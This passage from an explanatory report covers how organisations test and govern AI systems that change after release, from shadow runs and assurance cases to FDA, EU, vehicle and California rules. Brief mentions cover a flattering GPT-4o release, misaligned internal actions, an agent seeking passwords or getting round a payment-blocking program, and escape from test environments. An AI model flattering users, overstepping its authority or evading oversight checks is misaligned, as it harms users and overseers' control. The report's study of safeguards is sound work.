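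Saved invoices are always somewhat out of date, so the office might next try shadow running. The office would send each new invoice to both versions, use only the old version's answers and have a clerk review the disagreements. This costs twice as much to run, but the new version's mistakes don't affect how invoices are handled.

Shadow running is harder with an agent that acts. If both versions could make payments, every supplier would be paid twice. The office therefore has to give the shadow version simulated tools that record what it tried to do, but a simulated bank may not respond as the real one does. Conversations are also difficult, because once the shadow version gives a different reply, the user's next message no longer fits that reply.

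The office can then let the new version handle a random 5% of its 1,000 monthly invoices. If the new version has a serious fault that affects one invoice in five, about 10 invoices will be wrong that month instead of 200. A month of gradual release adds little to what the paired test already showed about small faults, because even if all 50 invoices are correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

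A provider with hundreds of millions of users gets plenty of data from a staged release, even at 1% of traffic. The difficulty is choosing what to measure, as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o showed. It is hard to say how well staged releases work in general, because the faults they catch rarely become public, while incidents like this one do.

Rollback means returning to the old version. A customer can do this only while the provider still offers the old model, which is a good reason to switch well before its retirement date. Rollback doesn't correct entries the new version has already made in the office's books or remove notes an agent has saved. If the office records which version produced each entry, it at least knows which ones to check.

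### Checks on the running system

Some faults will get through, so the office also needs checks on each answer. The simplest are short conventional programs that reject an account that isn't on the list or a payment larger than the invoice. They can confirm that an answer is possible but not that it is right. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation. A program that looked up every reference could have caught the nonexistent ones, but it would not have detected a real reference that failed to support the claim.

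For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend that every action with outside effects pass through a separate program that the agent cannot switch off. This program checks each action against what the agent is authorised to do, and its response depends on the danger. It might log a minor oddity, ask a person to confirm a doubtful payment, or isolate the whole system if the agent starts looking for passwords.

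OpenAI has some evidence that better monitoring helps. When it replayed a small set of cases in which a model had taken misaligned actions inside the company, new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions. This is encouraging, but known incidents are easier to catch than new ones.

Abstention can help if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the least confident 10% of answers contain half the errors. If the office sends those invoices to a clerk, the error rate among the rest falls from 6% to 3.3%. An update can upset this without changing accuracy. A new version that is more confident about everything will send fewer invoices to the clerk, so the office has to retest the confidence threshold as well as the answers.

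Human review is often the last safeguard, and people may overestimate it. A clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. The office could measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting ten faulty payments a month among the real ones and blocking any of these that the clerk approves. Even if the clerk catches all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, but a few months of results would narrow the estimate.

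When something goes wrong, the office should record what happened, which version was running and how many invoices it had processed by then. Reliability engineers use such records in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), where they check whether each repair worked. Pan and colleagues show why the amount of use matters. Their data cover disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, during tests on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019.

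| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (not clearly different from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The apparent slight fall in its rate over the two years could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the variation in its monthly counts, which was about twice what a simple random process would produce. They conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

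Cruise and Pony AI improved on this measure, but the data can't show which of their practices was responsible, or whether they had just moved to easier routes. The measure also counts disengagements rather than crashes, and it misses any dangerous moment in which nobody took over.

### Assurance cases whose evidence expires

The office now has test results, checking programs, staff procedures and a log. An assurance case connects them in a structured argument that the system is dependable enough for a stated use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Pan and colleagues call theirs a reliability case and add the conditions under which the evidence expires. Three lines of the office's case might read as follows.

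| Claim | Evidence | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the right account at least 92% of the time | A check of 600 random invoices | A new model, prompt or setting, or a different mix of suppliers |
| The agent cannot pay an unapproved bank account | Tests and a review of the blocking program | A change to that program, or a new way for the agent to reach the bank |
| Clerks catch most faulty payments | Planted faults | New staff, a heavier workload or a long period without planted faults |

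Pan and colleagues call for test results from the exact configuration in use. They recommend that engineers document any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Because a language model is opaque, engineers can't tell which abilities an update has left unchanged, so none of the evidence about the old model's answers can be relied on for the new one.

This is a strong reason to put the most important protections outside the model. Evidence about the blocking program remains valid when the model changes, because the program does the same thing whichever model requests a payment. But this holds only as long as the agent can't get around the program. A more capable version might ask a colleague to add a new supplier to the approved list, which the old one never tried. The office should therefore retest whether the agent can get around the program, even if it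 doesn't repeat the tests of the program itself.

Expiry conditions also miss silent changes, because the office can't withdraw evidence over an update it doesn't know about. Safety engineers use the term "dynamic safety case" for an argument that stays connected to monitoring while the system runs. Each claim in it has a measurement and a limit. The office might have a clerk check 25 random invoices a week, and suspend the accuracy claim if the error rate rises clearly above 8%. While the claim is suspended, clerks would check every invoice. The evidence would also expire after, say, three months, in case the weekly sample misses something.

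AI companies have begun to use the same idea for much larger risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. By November it had introduced safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. A model needs a review before moving from one stage to the next.

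A customer can learn little from this about ordinary reliability, because OpenAI's cases concern dangers such as a model escaping its test environment. A model could pass every review and still record a plumber's invoice as a travel expense.

It is also unclear how much assurance cases reduce failures. Pan and colleagues describe their main controls for agents as sound engineering practice, but say nobody has yet quantified the effect of these controls in the field. Most of the supporting studies use simulated tasks or deliberately introduced faults. Measuring the effect would require records of real failures, the version running at the time, and how much people had used that version. No public collection of such records exists.

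### Costs, narrow tests and conclusions decided in advance

Small users may find these practices too much work. At two minutes an invoice, the accounts office can check the paired test's 66 disagreements in just over two hours, while checking all 1,000 invoices would take 33 hours every month. But a shop that handles 40 invoices a month would need 15 months to collect 600. It would do better to keep checking every invoice, or to use the model only where a mistake is obvious and easy to correct. Shared tests could help such users, for instance through a trade association, though the shop's own suppliers may not resemble the ones in the test.

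Test sets also become narrow with use. If the office edits its prompt until the model does well on the same 600 invoices, the score will rise faster than the quality of the work. The office can set aside some invoices that nobody uses while editing the prompt. It can also add every failure from its log to the test set, so that each new version is tested on the cases the last one got wrong. Because those additions make the set harder, the office should use a separate random sample to estimate the ordinary error rate. Narrow tests partly explain why Anthropic at first missed the harm from the length limits in Claude Code's prompt.

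People may write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made, and better statistics cannot answer this objection. Suppose the office manager has promised the savings from the new model before anyone tests it. The manager could run the two versions on separate sets of 300 invoices, find no significant difference and declare the new one safe. The calculation would be correct, but a test that small would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a three-point fall, so it could support the switch more easily than a careful test could.

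The office can prevent some of this by writing down the size of the test and the largest acceptable loss before it sees any results, and by keeping a record of the tests that went badly. It can also ask somebody who gains nothing from the switch to examine the same data and argue against it. That person also needs the power to delay the switch, because objections can be overruled, as they were when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

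## Rules for products that change after approval

The law lets regulators delay the release of some products, but they usually examine one version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. That suits a hip implant better than a learned system, which its maker may want to retrain every few months, or a hosted model, which its provider may change every week. If every change needed approval, even repairs would have to wait, but if none did, the approved version would soon be out of use.

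### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A maker normally has to go back to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve some of these changes in advance, as part of its decision on the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that it contain:

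- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, or to support another brand of scanner. The plan cannot change what the device is for.

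Once FDA has approved the plan, the maker decides whether an update fits it. If so, the maker can release the update without asking FDA again, and keeps the evidence in its own files. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of an intensive-care monitor plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting nearly as many emergencies. The maker may release a version that does this. But if the retrained monitor can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new approval to offer it for that purpose. In another example, the maker of a ventilator program carries out a planned change but judges the results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This maker also needs a new approval, because it did not follow the agreed test. FDA can go to court if a maker departs from its plan.

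FDA recommends that makers use the device's labelling to tell users about the plan, warn them that updates may alter performance, and describe the changes as they introduce them. The law lets FDA require such labelling, but the guidance isn't binding.

Fibresolve has been through this process. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version, which used only the scan, in 2024. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

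| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of the 83 IPF patients identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity: share of the 217 other patients correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, with worst plausible losses, based on the 95% confidence intervals, of 1.2 points of sensitivity and 0.5 points of specificity. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients. The percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two, the negative flips. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the test is much stronger evidence that version 2 is not seriously worse than that it is better.

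A 10-point margin is generous for a test that finds only 41% of cases. With enough test patients, a version that found 32% could have passed and still met the separate requirement of more than 30%. In a group like this one, that version would miss seven or eight more of the 83 patients. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison cannot show how well either version works with newer scanners. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

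If a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, the software uses version 1 instead. A hospital that keeps its own record of Fibresolve's mistakes therefore needs to know which version produced each result.

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For 74% of the plans, public documents described how the maker would notify users. Most of these makers intended to change the label or instructions, and 30% intended to write to users directly. A radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread its instructions, so a maker could follow its plan exactly and still leave many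 users unaware of an update.

Use of the plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025. The devices' public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or any level of decline that would trigger retraining. The makers may monitor their devices privately, but as far as outsiders can tell, the plans control what the maker changes and do little about drift in a model that nobody has changed.

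A hosted general-purpose model falls under these rules only when somebody offers it for a medical purpose. A company that built a diagnostic device on one would have trouble writing a plan, because it could not list the changes its supplier would make.

### The EU's test of substantial modification

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of product. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and safety-critical products. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For many systems, the provider does this assessment itself. The accounts office's invoice reader would not normally be high-risk, but a program that ranked the office's job applicants would be.

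Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

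This exception resembles the FDA's plan but is much vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider can therefore avoid later work by describing possible changes broadly.

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the modification is probably substantial, and the retailer takes over the provider's duties. Other cases are harder. The retailer might use the vendor's own settings page to alter the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Or the vendor might replace the language model underneath, which could change the program's accuracy considerably. In both cases, the answer depends on what the first assessment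 covered. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines. (Schnurr's series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold.)

A change to one system can also cause harm through another that nobody modified. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's maker releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse, although neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

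Existing EU guidance on product rules lets a maker skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification has not affected. This is sensible for a machine with a new motor guard, but hard to apply to an opaque model.

The Act's post-market monitoring rules also require providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. This could catch what an assessment of changes misses, such as a shift in who applies or a bug the provider introduced by accident. Providers must give the organisation using the system instructions that include any changes defined in advance, but the Act does not require a separate notice for every update.

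None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. Most systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives their providers a reason to put off large improvements.

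A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring. It also has no conformity assessment to compare a new version with, so the test for substantial modification fits it poorly. If a company turns the chatbot into a tool that filters CVs, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for changes to a model it does not control. Schnurr finds little in the Act on how the companies involved should tell one another about modifications. It is also unclear whether an A/B test of a new version counts as research or release.

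Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as keeping technical documentation up to date for companies that build on their models. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These inquiries are not findings of wrongdoing, and they don't test the modification rules, which nobody can enforce before December 2027.

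### Cars: approving the process, or recalling the result

For years, car makers have sent software updates to vehicles already on the road. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU and several countries outside it, requires a maker to have an approved system for managing updates before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The approval authority checks that system, and the maker then assesses whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval covered. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority.

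The regulation also provides for a number that identifies the software relevant to an approval. The maker must change this number when an update leads to a new or extended approval, and inspectors can read it from the car. The number gives inspectors something close to the stable reference that customers of hosted models lack, but it only tracks changes that the maker has recognised as relevant. Before an update runs, the maker must tell the user its purpose and which functions it changes.

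US regulators do not approve cars before sale. Makers certify their own vehicles and can change the software as they like. But a maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars for free. The maker must file a recall even if the repair is an over-the-air software update. NHTSA reminded Tesla of this in October 2021, after Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency lights but did not file a recall.

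A recall can be mainly a public record of a fault the maker has already fixed. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars that might hit chains and gates, months after updating their software.

NHTSA can also investigate whether a repair worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software meant to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot steered. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had kept crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Nobody has a comparable duty to report a fault in how a chatbot handles invoices, or to show that a repair worked.

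### California's reports on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies directly to hosted general-purpose models if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

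The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts. Outsiders can then at least compare a developer's conduct with its own rule. But the law is mainly about catastrophic risks, so a complete report could contain nothing that helps the accounts office. A new system prompt, router or default effort setting would probably not need a report, because it doesn't change the model itself.

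| Rule | Who first decides that a change matters | What users learn | Is a hosted general-purpose model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The maker, within limits FDA has approved | Updated labelling, sometimes a direct notice | Only for a medical purpose |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | The provider; authorities can disagree | Instructions that include planned changes | Only within a high-risk system |
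| UN Regulation 156 | The car maker, using an approved process | Purpose and effects, before the update | Only as part of a vehicle |
| US vehicle recalls | The car maker; NHTSA can order a recall | A notice of the defect and the repair | Only as part of a vehicle |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A public report on substantial changes | Yes, if it is large enough |

### Whether thresholds let too much through

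Critics of these thresholds can point to the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, most of which these rules would have treated as routine maintenance. Under each rule, the company that makes a change is also the first to judge its importance, and it may have a launch date to meet.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a maker may release any version whose sensitivity is less than 10 percentage points below the previous version's. Three updates that each lose 9 points would all pass, but together they would reduce sensitivity from 80% to 53%. If the maker instead compared each version with the one the regulator approved, the second update would fail. FDA's example of the intensive-care monitor uses that comparison. For the EU, Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but adds that regulators would have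 to weigh this against the extra work for providers.

The usual reply is that requiring approval for every change would delay repairs. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application for a modified device within 90 days, counting only its own review time. At that pace, a provider that changed its service weekly would have about a dozen applications waiting at once. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and making users wait three months for that would have been absurd. Schnurr also worries that providers will stop improving their systems if each improvement requires new paperwork.

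This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a weak one against requiring notice. Under US recall law, for example, a company can repair a fault at once and report it within days. With a dated notice that the model, prompt or default settings had changed, the accounts office would have known when to test again, even if the provider thought the change too small to matter.

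Customers who received a notice every time OpenAI's system fingerprint changed would soon stop reading the notices. A provider could instead announce only changes to the weights, prompts, filters and default settings, and keep a searchable log of the rest. It might need to wait a short time before publishing the details of security fixes.

Requiring approval or notice of changes does not help when a company does not know it has made a change, as with the bugs in Claude's servers in 2025. Rules can address such faults only by requiring providers to measure the running service and investigate complaints. The EU will require this kind of monitoring for high-risk systems from December 2027, but the requirement will not cover the accounts office's invoice reader, which will not count as high-risk.
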